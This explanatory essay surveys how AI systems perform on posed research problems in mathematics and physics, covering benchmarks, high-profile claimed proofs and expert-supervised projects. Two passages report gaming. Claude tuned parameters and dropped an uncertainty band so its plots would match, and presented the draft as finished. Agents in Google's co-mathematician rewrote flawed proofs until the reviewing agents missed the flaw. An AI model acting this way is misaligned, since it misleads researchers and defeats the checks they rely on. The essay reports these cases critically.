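Suppose a mathematician runs Claude Opus 4.6 in Zimmer and colleagues' framework, which works with any leading language model. She gives Claude a conjecture, her failed attempts and a plan, and leaves it to work overnight.

The framework calls this arrangement "research associate", which puts the system at the rank of a postdoc. The title gives her colleagues a rough idea of how to treat it, as a system that can take on a substantial piece of work without hourly instructions. But it obscures that she chose the problem and must still check the proof and establish that it is new. The system's responsibilities are closer to a doctoral student's, and its rank doesn't indicate whether its proofs are usually right.

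On King's scale, the same system is probably at level 3, because it chooses and carries out its own attempts at a question she has set. The level makes her share of the work clear. It would still be 3 if all the system's proofs were wrong, and it would drop to 1 if she used the same model only to look up papers.

The model's time horizon is 12 hours, though METR reports wide uncertainty. This is the only one of the three grades based on measured success. Going by this grade, a task of a few hours seems reasonable to hand over if it resembles METR's software problems. Work on a conjecture may not, and METR measured the model in a different harness.

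The horizon is also easy to confuse with how long an agent runs. Zimmer and colleagues' longest session lasted more than 20 hours, but that was elapsed time, and an agent can spend much of it waiting. In one session they show, the agent had been running for over eight hours and was idle until a scheduled check on its experiments. A person might need far more or far less than eight hours to do the same work.

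## Can AI solve research problems that people pose?

A posed problem is one that someone has already chosen and stated precisely, such as a conjecture that a mathematician leaves with Claude overnight. AI systems now solve many such problems, but their success rate depends heavily on which problems people give them. In October 2026, researchers reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved 98% of a set of unpublished physics problems whose contributors already had the answers. AI judges gave the same model a score of about 14% on another set of problems, which nobody was known to have solved.

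### Fifty unpublished physics problems

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 problems from specialists in theoretical physics. They asked each specialist for the hardest problem they could offer that was related to current research and had an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and not available anywhere. Some specialists chose a problem from their own notes that they had solved but never published. More often, specialists altered a calculation from one of their recent papers so that the old answer no longer applied.

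Chandra and colleagues estimate that a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, and that physicists in neighbouring specialties would need much longer. They did not measure an expert baseline. FrontierScience discarded problems that AI could already solve, but Chandra and colleagues kept them because they wanted a fair sample of research calculations.

Each agent got the problem without hints and usually had up to eight hours. It could run code on both the "realistic" and "isolated" tracks, but could search the web only on the "realistic" one. The contributors' answers were numbers, or formulas that the team had turned into numbers, so a program could do the marking.

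| Agent's model | Solved with web search | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's realistic run cost $116 in all, or $2.33 a problem. Astra scored 98% with web search and 92% without it, but the difference may be due to chance, because each agent attempted each problem only once per track. An agent with a true success rate of 92% would solve 49 or more of 50 problems about one time in twelve. The high scores without web search are surprising, because many of the problems depend on formulas from particular papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

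With web search, Astra failed only one problem, which gave it a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. No other agent solved it either, and the intended solution departs slightly from the terms of the question. Several of Astra's other answers looked wrong at first, but each time the contributors checked, they found that Astra was right and the mistake was in their own solution. That is impressive, although nobody would have noticed a mistake that Astra and a contributor both made.

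Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist extends an existing result with known techniques. Supervisors often give these problems to graduate students who are starting research, and some of the results would be publishable. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems, so they can't rule out that answers leaked to the models. Chandra and colleagues still think some models may now be better than the best human researchers at concrete calculations.

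### The black-string problem

One of the 50 problems concerns a black string, which is a black hole stretched out along an extra dimension. Two surfaces called branes, each tilted 18 degrees from the vertical, bound the space around it. The agent has to find the Page time, roughly the moment when the entropy of the black hole's radiation stops rising. A physicist would solve the problem in four steps.

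1. Find the paper that solved a similar problem in five dimensions. The question is so terse that most physicists would need the paper to understand the terms.

2. Adapt the equations to the four dimensions in the question. This is straightforward but easy to get wrong.

3. Solve the equations numerically. They have no exact solution, and they misbehave at the end points, so the physicist first works out an approximation there. She then uses a method called shooting: guess a starting value, follow the solution to the other end, see how far it misses, and adjust the guess.

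4. Compare the areas of two kinds of surface. One grows with time and the other doesn't, and the Page time is when they are equal.

One of the earlier paper's authors took about a day to solve this problem. Chandra and colleagues think that few other people could have solved it before modern agents, and that those few would have taken several days. Astra and Opus 5.5 both solved it with web search. Gemini and GLM found the right paper but failed at the second step because they used the paper's five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Without web search, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek measured the lengths of curves instead of areas.

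The two kinds of surface to compare are given in the question. An agent that solves it shows it can find a method, adapt it and carry it out accurately. But a physicist had already decided that the Page time of this black string was worth knowing and that comparing surfaces would reveal it.

### First Proof

In February, 11 mathematicians had run a similar test called First Proof. They took ten lemmas (smaller results used to prove a larger theorem) from papers they had written but not yet released. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, reports that anyone, including AI companies, had a week to prove them. A program could mark the physics answers, but experts had to read these because they were whole proofs.

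In the team's own trials, the best publicly available models had proved two of the ten problems. OpenAI's internal model apparently proved five, and Google DeepMind's Aletheia six, though experts disagree about one of Aletheia's proofs. Each solved several problems that the other could not, and together they at least partly solved as many as eight. Amateurs and professionals who linked public models into networks proved only one problem beyond the original two.

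The companies may have had better models or better harnesses, or their mathematicians may have helped in ways they did not disclose. Google said that Aletheia had worked with "absolutely no human intervention". OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that at least two of the problems had been open for years before the organisers solved them. For the second round, the organisers decided to prompt the models themselves and hire anonymous reviewers, so that they would know whether anyone had helped.

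Andrew Blumberg, one of the organisers, described the answers to his own problem in Columbia News' *Could AI Supplant a Mathematician?* (2026). The public models guessed the correct formula, but they based their proofs on an easier version in the literature and made small errors. Several models also cited papers that don't exist. He said he would have considered this "a good start" from a graduate student. The two problems these models did solve were close to published results.

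Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who was not involved, was impressed by the number of solutions but told Howlett that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". They would bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation, or cite a theorem as if it were stronger than it is. A student's mistakes are usually easier to find, because the student isn't good enough to write a convincing proof around them. These models are at least eight months old, and all predate Astra.

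### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, many of which can be stated in a sentence. Thomas Bloom lists them on a website, which has become a popular place to test AI. In October 2025, Kevin Weil credited GPT-5 with solving ten of these problems, but the solutions turned out to come from old papers. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom knew of no solution. He called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to *AI and Math State of the Art*.

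Models solved some of the problems in 2026. Chandra and colleagues cite a write-up of a solution to problem 728 by Aristotle, an AI system that writes proofs for a computer to check. In May, Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, wrote in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026) that a model has a good chance of solving a problem if there is an easy argument that people have missed. He says that when a model's argument looks clever, it often turns out to have precedents, but that a lot of perfectly good human mathematics also combines existing ideas.

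A much more important result followed 12 days later. Suppose someone draws *n* points on a sheet of paper and counts the pairs exactly one centimetre apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the largest possible count grows only very slightly faster than *n*. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved this, so some arrangements have more such pairs than he thought possible. Knowledge Hub Media's *OpenAI Just Solved a Problem That Stumped Mathematicians for 80 Years* (2026) reports that a group of prominent mathematicians verified the proof, including several who had criticised the claims of the previous October. Bloom co-wrote a paper of remarks on it. Gowers called the result a milestone. Litt wrote that it was the first result by an autonomous AI that he found exciting in itself, and not only as a sign of things to come.

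OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results that summer, each a solution to a long-standing problem or substantial progress on one. OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. Without that number, readers can't tell whether OpenAI succeeded on ten problems out of 12 or ten out of 1,200.

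Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős has a fixed set of 68 unsolved Erdős problems. Astra solved two of them (3%) within the budget, and reportedly five (7%) in all.

### Gowers's experiment

Also in May, Gowers ran his own test of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with questions he chose from a paper by the mathematician Mel Nathanson about sums of whole numbers. He said the model had produced "a piece of PhD-level research in an hour or so".

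Adding every pair of numbers in the set {0, 1, 2}, including each number to itself, gives five different sums: 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The set {0, 1, 3} gives six: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. A set of *k* numbers has at least 2*k* − 1 different sums and at most *k*(*k* + 1)/2, and every count in between is possible. Nathanson had proved that a set with any of these counts can be built from numbers no larger than 2^*k* − 1, and he asked whether smaller numbers would do.

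After 17 minutes, ChatGPT produced a construction in which the largest number grows only like *k*², the best possible rate. When *k* is 20, 2^*k* − 1 is over a million and *k*² is 400, although the real limit is some multiple of *k*². Nathanson had built his sets around powers of two, whose sums never coincide. ChatGPT replaced the powers of two with a known, more compact set that has the same property.

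Gowers then asked about sums of *h* numbers instead of two. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had proved a limit that grows exponentially with *k*. ChatGPT first improved this in a way that Rajagopal calls routine, then reduced it to a fixed power of *k* for each *h*, with an idea he calls "original and clever". Rajagopal had used sequences such as 1, 4, 16, 64, where each number is four times the previous one. These give the right pattern of coinciding sums, but the numbers soon become enormous. ChatGPT started with a more compact set that has no unwanted coincidences, then expanded it to include four times each member. The resulting set has about half as many pairs in which one number is four times the other, and its numbers grow far more slowly.

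Rajagopal says he would have been very proud to find this idea after a week or two of thinking. The new limit is still far from the best that might be possible. For sums of three numbers, his version grows like the 270th power of *k*, while the true value could grow as slowly as about the third power.

Gowers judged the work equivalent to "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD", though not an amazing one, because it relied heavily on Rajagopal's ideas.

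He also says that his own mathematical input was zero, but Rajagopal did contribute mathematically. Rajagopal writes that he asked ChatGPT, through Gowers, whether there were sets that behaved like his sequences but contained only fairly small numbers. He had no idea whether this was possible, but his question directed ChatGPT to the part of his proof to replace. He was also one of the few people who could quickly check the answer.

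Gowers does not know how far the result applies outside combinatorics. Mathematicians in combinatorics usually start from a question and work backwards, but those in other areas often follow a set of ideas to see where it leads, and have to tell interesting observations from dull ones.

### What a formal proof check guarantees

Rajagopal read ChatGPT's proof and said it was almost certainly correct. Few people have time to check a proof of more than a hundred pages, so companies increasingly publish a version that a computer can check. Most use Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the basic axioms or something already proved.

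Suppose the theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. The programmer first defines an even number as 2 times some whole number, then takes two even numbers, 2*m* and 2*n*, and shows that their sum is 2(*m* + *n*), which fits the definition. If the programmer wrote 2*m* + *n* by mistake, Lean would reject the step.

But Lean can't check whether the definition is the one the programmer meant. If she accidentally defined an even number as 1 times some whole number, every whole number would count as even. Lean would accept the proof, but the theorem would be worthless. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* says that people must still check that the statement in Lean is equivalent to the one they set out to prove. They must also check that the code makes no extra assumptions. This is usually far less work than reading the whole proof, because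 only the definitions, the statement and the assumptions can contain an error.

A formal check also says nothing about whether a theorem is new or important, or whether anyone can learn from its proof.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow can become infinite in a finite time.

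The official description allows four answers. In statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. In C and D, a flow can break down even if the force acting on it is smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims a proof of C and D in which a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inwards faster and faster.

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questioned whether a breakdown under an outside force satisfies the institute's terms. The wording of C allows it, and Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". The proof leaves open whether a fluid can break down with no outside force.

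OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on an unreleased model, and they found the proof after 88 hours. Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the computing for the solution cost $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices.

People typed in the problem and also directed the agents' work. They gave statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. When a smaller group solved a related problem about fluids without friction, people moved agents from the other Millennium Problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on.

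The mathematics built on earlier human work too. According to Quanta Magazine, the approach relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had combined infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. Their method produced a force that was not smooth, and the remaining step was to make it smooth. OpenAI started work after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Problems, which was a reason to think that such a problem might now be solvable. The rumour was false. It turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had used AI to solve some closely related problems.

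Buckmaster believes OpenAI knew more about the pair's approach than it has admitted. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

By late September most mathematicians accepted the proof, according to Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who told NPR that the Lean code had compiled. He also said the 166-page paper "is not written for humans" and does not explain which parts are important. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from it. He and 24 other Fields medallists signed a statement on 11 September criticising the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

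### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 groups of results in algebra, geometry, computer science and other fields. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts include claimed solutions to famous problems such as the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of what computers can approximate efficiently.

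Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of the papers within a day because of errors. A wrong sign had invalidated the argument in one paper and affected two related ones, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions or citations. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small share, but it reflects only the errors that OpenAI had identified after one day.

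By mid-October, OpenAI had released Lean versions of many of the proofs. For these, a person needs to check little more than the statements and their assumptions. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the manuscripts without Lean versions may contain errors. Lean would have caught a sign error that broke an argument, so the withdrawn papers presumably had no complete Lean proof. The independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the results, and the wider community had not by then confirmed the most famous claims.

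Even correct papers may be of little use at first. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. The colleague tried to read the paper and said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". The article also quotes ChatGPT calling one of the major results "a serious hallucination", but this is weak evidence about whether the result is correct, because models can make mistakes when judging proofs as well as when writing them.

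### Problems that nobody had solved

OpenAI chose which manuscripts to publish, so a fixed list of open problems gives a better idea of the success rate. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) compiled one, *OpenProblemBench*, with 46 problems in mathematics and 36 in physics. They searched the literature to confirm that each problem was still open, and summarized its background, assumptions and progress so far. One is Goldbach's conjecture, proposed in 1742, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

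Seven models each had up to 12 hours per problem and no web access. There was no answer key, so four of the models judged all the answers, including their own. Astra was not one of the judges. Each judge decided whether an answer solved the problem, made partial progress or achieved nothing relevant. Astra solved 15, 13, 9 or 9 of the 82 problems, depending on the judge, for an average of 14.0%. No other model averaged more than about 7%.

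GPT-5.6 Sol, which like Astra is an OpenAI model, graded Astra more generously than the other three judges did and was strict with most of the other companies' models. But Astra came first with all four judges. Mathematicians might still disagree that the solutions are complete, since the four judges are all AI models and may miss the same gaps.

Two models came close to solving one of the physics problems but did not succeed. The problem concerns an estimate that the chemist Linus Pauling made of the disorder in ice. The question is whether the estimate's error disappears as each point in a network gets more neighbours, however large the network is. Qwen3.8-Max proved that it does only when the size of the network is tied to the number of neighbours. Kimi-K3 reduced one family of cases to another statement, which it did not prove. A third model, Astra, found a limit on the error that does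 not depend on the network's size, and all four judges accepted its proof.

The rates in the tests differ because the people who ran them chose different kinds of problems and counted different things as success.

| Problems | Did anyone have a solution? | Who or what checked the answers? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheoPhysEval | Yes, the contributors | A program that compared numbers | Astra: 98% of 50 |
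| First Proof, first round | Yes, the organisers | Mathematicians | OpenAI 5 of 10, Google DeepMind 6 of 10 |
| OpenAI's October release | None known | OpenAI, and Lean for many proofs | 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems |
| OpenProblemBench | None known | Four AI judges | Astra: 14% of 82 |

The most important difference is that the physicists who contributed to TheoPhysEval had already solved the problems they contributed, usually by adapting a method that had just worked. At least some specialists have tried and failed to solve each open problem, and the method it needs may not exist yet. Nobody would expect a good doctoral student to solve 98% of a list that includes Goldbach's conjecture, so 14% is remarkable if the judges are right.

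Li and colleagues also required a complete argument, while the physics agents only had to give the right number. Astra's average is much higher, at 84%, if attempts that the judges said made substantial partial progress also count. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports a similar measure for AlphaEvolve, a system that improves its own programs over many generations. Gómez-Serrano and three colleagues tried it on 67 problems, and it slightly improved the best known result on 23 of them.

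Effort also varied enormously. Astra had 12 hours on a problem in OpenProblemBench, while OpenAI used 10,000 agents and a stronger model on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI left out the October results it considered less significant, and one group may cover several problems, so the apparent success rate of about 9% may not be accurate.

### What the person who poses a problem supplies

Mathematicians' opinions of these systems have risen quickly. Terence Tao compared o1 to a mediocre graduate student in September 2024, but by March 2026 he called models "ready for primetime". Litt complained about pages of garbage that same March, but by May he was excited by a model's disproof of a conjecture. Both mathematicians were judging how models worked on problems that people had chosen.

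A solver learns a lot from a well-posed problem: that someone considers the question worth answering, which objects matter, and what would count as an answer. If the problem comes from an unpublished paper, the solver also learns that an answer exists and that current methods can probably reach it. The black-string question even specified which surfaces to compare. The equivalent in the botany student's project would be to ask an agent to compare leaf fall under shaded and unshaded lamps on one street, which would give the agent everything she learned from a wasted autumn.

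Chandra and colleagues say that a concrete calculation comes late in the process of doing physics. Someone first has to build a theory, ask the right question about it, and turn that question into something a person or a program can calculate. If the problem proves too hard, a good researcher finds a simpler one that is equally interesting. In their experience, agents are bad at changing direction like this and, when asked for new problems, concentrate on details that people find dull. Chandra and colleagues can't quantify this, and they accept that other physicists may have had better results.

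Chandra and colleagues note that people with no formal training in mathematics have prompted agents to solve open problems. They cite a counterexample to a conjecture about the polynomial counterparts of prime numbers. But a number theorist, Dinesh Thakur, had posed the conjecture, which is named after him.

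## How well does AI work as a supervised research student?

A researcher can supervise an AI system while it works on a problem, as they would a doctoral student. Three projects from late 2025 and early 2026, one in mathematics and two in physics, show in detail how this worked. In all three, experts supplied the question and checked the answer, while the systems did much of the work that a student would do. In two of the projects, the systems also had ideas that the experts had missed.

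### Schwartz's experiment with Claude

In the last two weeks of December 2025, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz supervised Claude Opus 4.5 on a calculation in particle physics. In a guest post about the project for Claude's developer, Anthropic, he writes that first-year theory students in his department (G1s) mostly take courses. Second-years (G2s) begin research with well-defined projects that are almost sure to succeed, often follow-ups to earlier work. Older students choose their own direction and sometimes discover that the original question was wrong. Schwartz gave Claude a G2 project because he was confident that he could do it himself and check every step.

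The project concerned the C-parameter, a number from 0 to 1 that describes the spray of particles from a collision between an electron and a positron. Two jets in opposite directions give 0, and a spray that is the same in all directions gives 1. For three massless particles the formula is:

C = 6(1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂)(1 − *x*₃) / (*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃)

Each *x* is one particle's share of the energy, scaled so that the three add up to 2. C is largest when each share is 2/3, which gives 6 × (1/3)³ / (2/3)³ = 3/4. Any higher value requires a fourth particle. The simplest approximation therefore drops suddenly to zero at 3/4, and the next one has an infinite spike just above it. Physicists call this spot a Sudakov shoulder. They can smooth out the spike by adding up the largest terms from every level of approximation, a technique called resummation. *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using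 Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026) extends a method that Schwartz and two colleagues had developed for two similar quantities.

Schwartz first asked all the leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, and they "failed pitifully". He then coached Claude using only text prompts. He could not edit files or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in calculations by GPT or Gemini if he had used only text prompts to get them.

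The three models each drew up a plan and merged the best ideas, and Claude divided the result into 102 tasks. It wrote a summary of each task in a separate file so that it could look up earlier results. By the end of the third day it had finished 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft. Anthropic gives these totals for the project:

| Measure | Total |
|---|---|
| Drafts of the paper | 110 |
| Sessions with Claude | 270 |
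| Messages | 51,248 |
| Text read by the model | About 27.5 million tokens (word fragments) |
| Text written by the model | About 8.6 million tokens |
| Computing time for simulations | About 40 hours |
| Schwartz's time | About 50–60 hours |

Schwartz can't have typed many of those messages, since that would have meant typing one about every four seconds. Most were presumably automatic exchanges between Claude and its tools.

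### The errors that Schwartz caught

The first draft looked professional, but when Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make its plots match instead of looking for the mistakes that made them differ. For one plot, he had asked for a band that combined three kinds of uncertainty. Claude decided that one kind was too large and left it out, then altered the curve to make it smoother.

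The most serious mistake was in the formula that the rest of the paper depended on. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz needed hours to confirm that it was the problem. He then told Claude which part was wrong and that it had to derive a new one from first principles, which it did. The draft also claimed, without a derivation, that low-energy radiation raises C in proportion to its energy. The correct relation depends on the square of a momentum, and the finished paper uses it to explain the sudden drop at 3/4.

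Schwartz caught errors like these by reading the paper section by section and asking Claude to check again until it found no new errors, because Claude tended to stop after finding one. He also told it which standard tests to run, and each one revealed bugs. He says a student who didn't know how to do these tests might take two weeks over each, but Claude took about five minutes. He had GPT and Gemini check the detailed working as well. Agreement among all three models was a good sign but not proof, because in a few places they had all missed the same terms.

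According to the paper's abstract, Claude performed all the calculations. This slightly overstates Claude's part, since Schwartz says GPT solved the hardest integral and Claude incorporated the answer. He wanted to make Claude a co-author, but the site where he posted the paper doesn't allow it, on the grounds that a model can't take responsibility. He accepted the point and took full responsibility himself. In his account, he doesn't mention any other physicist checking the calculation.

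Schwartz concluded that models reached the G1 level around August 2025 and the G2 level by December. He estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a G2 student. Working alone would therefore have taken about six to eleven times as long as the two weeks the project took, so his claim of a tenfold gain is at the optimistic end. He expects models to reach PhD or postdoc level by about March 2027. He calls this a "blunt extrapolation", and it rests on two impressions formed four months apart.

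The G2 label is more informative than most because he describes what a G2 student does and how much help they need. Claude had that help throughout, including from the co-inventor of the method.

### The gluon formula

Schwartz knew how to do the calculation he gave Claude, but in the gluon project of February 2026, GPT-5.2 found a formula that the physicists had tried and failed to find.

A scattering amplitude is a quantity from which physicists calculate the probability of a particle collision. Each gluon has positive or negative helicity, depending roughly on whether its spin points along or against its direction of travel. According to textbooks, if exactly one gluon has negative helicity, the amplitude is zero in the simplest approximation. Andrew Strominger of Harvard and his colleagues Alfredo Guevara and David Skinner suspected that this was not always true.

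The usual proof that single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are zero requires a convenient choice of reference direction. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) shows that this choice is impossible when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way, because it would involve dividing by zero. This alignment requires complex numbers or a spacetime with two time dimensions, so it doesn't occur in collisions in ordinary spacetime. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) attributes part of the insight to earlier work by Edward Witten and others, and none of it to the model.

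The physicists derived a general rule for these amplitudes and worked out the cases of three to six gluons by hand. The expression for six already had 32 terms. They hoped for a simpler one and tried ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, but it "just fumbled", Strominger says in Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). In January 2026 he took the problem to OpenAI at the invitation of his former student Alex Lupsasca, who works there.

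GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the expressions for the case in which one gluon decays into all the others. It noticed a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons, *n*. Apart from some standard factors, the amplitude is a product of *n* − 2 terms of the form:

½(*s* + *t*)

Here *s* and *t* are each +1 or −1, depending on the momenta. If they agree, the term is +1 or −1, and if they differ, it is 0. For six gluons, the amplitude is the product of four such terms. If three terms are +1 and one is −1, the amplitude is 1 × 1 × 1 × (−1) = −1. If *s* and *t* differ in any term, the amplitude is 0.

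OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that the company's internal model also reached this formula during the 12 hours it spent on the proof. The proof shows that almost everything in the physicists' general rule vanishes in this case, and what remains equals the product. The physicists checked the formula by hand with a standard method that builds large amplitudes from smaller ones, and also confirmed that it behaves correctly when one gluon's energy approaches zero. Checking and writing took them a week.

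The physicists' and models' contributions are fairly clear, except that Krys believes GPT-5.2 also helped to find the special case in which the formula holds. Neither the paper nor OpenAI's announcement mentions this. Two of the five authors, Lupsasca and Kevin Weil, worked for OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in the result. Other work has begun to cite the result, including *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026), which derives the textbook zero for ordinary momenta and notes the exception.

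This problem also suited a language model unusually well. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed, whom OpenAI quotes, says finding a simple formula is fiddly work he has long thought computers might automate.

For the follow-up on gravity, the physicists published their conversation with GPT-5.2 Pro. Some of the prompts Krys quotes are as short as "go ahead" and "yes please do that". Others give more guidance, such as naming a theorem to use or asking for a special case in which the result becomes simpler. The model found such a case, and *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) gives the example of five gravitons, where an expression that expands to 44 terms becomes a product of three short brackets. A supervisor could give prompts as short as "go ahead" only to an experienced student, although GPT-5.2 Pro also had the whole gluon paper to use as a template.

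### Google's AI co-mathematician

Schwartz organised Claude's work largely by hand, copying text between models and telling each one what to check. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google DeepMind that automates much of this. A mathematician discusses the problem with a coordinating agent and approves a research question and a list of goals. The coordinator then starts several lines of work in parallel, each with its own agents to search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. The mathematician can read the results and redirect the work at any time.

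Reviewing agents check each report, and a line of work counts as finished only when all of them approve. If they can't agree, the system marks the report as unfinished and warns the mathematician. It also keeps a record of failed attempts.

Marc Lackenby, one of the first users, tried it on an open problem about finite groups. Mathematicians can describe a group by a few elements and some rules for combining them. For example, one element *a* with the rule *a*³ = 1 gives a group of three elements, and removing the rule makes the group infinite. The problem asks whether every finite group has a description in which removing any one of the rules makes the group infinite.

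The system tried separately to prove and disprove this. In trying to disprove it, the system found two descriptions that lacked the property, but they didn't settle the question, since the same group might have another description that had it. A reviewing agent then noticed a method that might prove the answer was yes, and the other agents wrote it up. Another review found a gap in the argument. Lackenby read the rejected proof, saw what he called a "really, really clever proof strategy", and realised he knew how to fill the gap. The system completed the proof, and he generalised it and added examples.

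Neither Lackenby nor the system solved the problem alone. He thinks the system works best for users who know the area. Someone who didn't know it would probably have discarded a proof marked as wrong.

The reviewing agents can also make a bad proof worse. Zheng and colleagues report that an agent that can't repair an argument sometimes rewrites it until the reviewers no longer notice the flaw. In other cases, the agents never agree and their reasoning gets steadily worse. They describe the models' judgment about unexpected difficulties as "far behind human capabilities".

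On the original version of FrontierMath's Tier 4, the system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), while its underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had scored 19%. Epoch AI entered the problems itself and no mathematician helped during the test, so the gain comes from the harness and the extra computing it uses. The standard test limits tokens, but the system had no limit. The result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from parallel work and reviews, or how much a supervisor would add.

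### Which steps the experts kept

The seven steps of the botany student's project give a rough way to compare the three cases.

| Step | Schwartz and Claude | The gluon formula | Lackenby and the co-mathematician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Schwartz | Physicists | Lackenby, from a published list |
| Finding what is known | Claude | Physicists | Agents |
| Designing the study | Models, with tests chosen by Schwartz | Physicists; a model for the proof | Agents |
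| Carrying it out | Claude, with one integral by GPT | Physicists up to six gluons, then models | Agents |
| Checking it | Schwartz, GPT and Gemini | Physicists | Reviewing agents and Lackenby |
| Changing course | Schwartz | Not documented | Agents, then Lackenby |
| Reporting and defending it | Claude wrote; Schwartz is responsible | Physicists | Agents drafted; Lackenby revised |

Supervisors give human students much of the same help. They often choose a new student's question, and Schwartz says he would also have checked everything in a student's first project. The 50 to 60 hours he spent are about what a year of weekly one-hour meetings would take. Using Claude therefore shortened the project by many months, but may not have saved Schwartz much time.

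A student's mistakes usually emerge over months, but Claude gave him a complete draft in three days and presented it as finished. The gluon project was closer to asking a specialist colleague for help than to supervising a student, because the physicists supplied worked examples and the model supplied the step they couldn't find.

### Learning from correction

A supervisor corrects a student partly so that the student won't need the same correction again. The botany student will probably think of hanging thermometers before her next experiment. Claude kept returning to textbook conventions even after Schwartz made it write down the ones he wanted. He put standing instructions in a file, including a ban on phrases that skip steps in a derivation, but found that such files helped only a little with honest checking.

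Models improve between projects mainly because companies release new ones. Strominger's group didn't teach ChatGPT anything between its failure in 2025 and its success in 2026. A professor who spends a year supervising a student gets a more independent researcher, while two weeks working with Claude produce a paper and some reusable instructions. The next year, the professor will probably have a better model, which everyone else can use too.

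Giving routine research work to AI could also affect the supply of supervisors. Schwartz was relieved to hand over this work, but he says that students learn largely by doing it. Anthropic's roundup describes a similar worry at SAIR, a research foundation that Terence Tao co-founded, that AI may remove the entry-level work in which researchers learn to judge results. Schwartz could recognise a plausible but wrong formula because he had spent years on such calculations.

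### The projects that failed

All three cases are successes that somebody chose to publish. Schwartz picked a problem he knew he could solve, and says that most of his ambitious attempts since then have failed. Strominger picked one he could state clearly. Zheng and colleagues thank more than 30 people for testing the co-mathematician but describe three users' projects, and acknowledge that other users found it less effective.

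None of these accounts includes a success rate, which a supervisor would need to estimate how much time a paper takes. If each attempt took 55 hours of supervision and one in four succeeded (an invented rate), each finished paper would take an average of 220 hours. The average would be lower if failures became obvious early, as they sometimes do. Semon Rezchikov, another user of the co-mathematician, said it helped him quickly reach a dead end on an idea that could have taken him a week.

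### Can AI learn to ask good questions?

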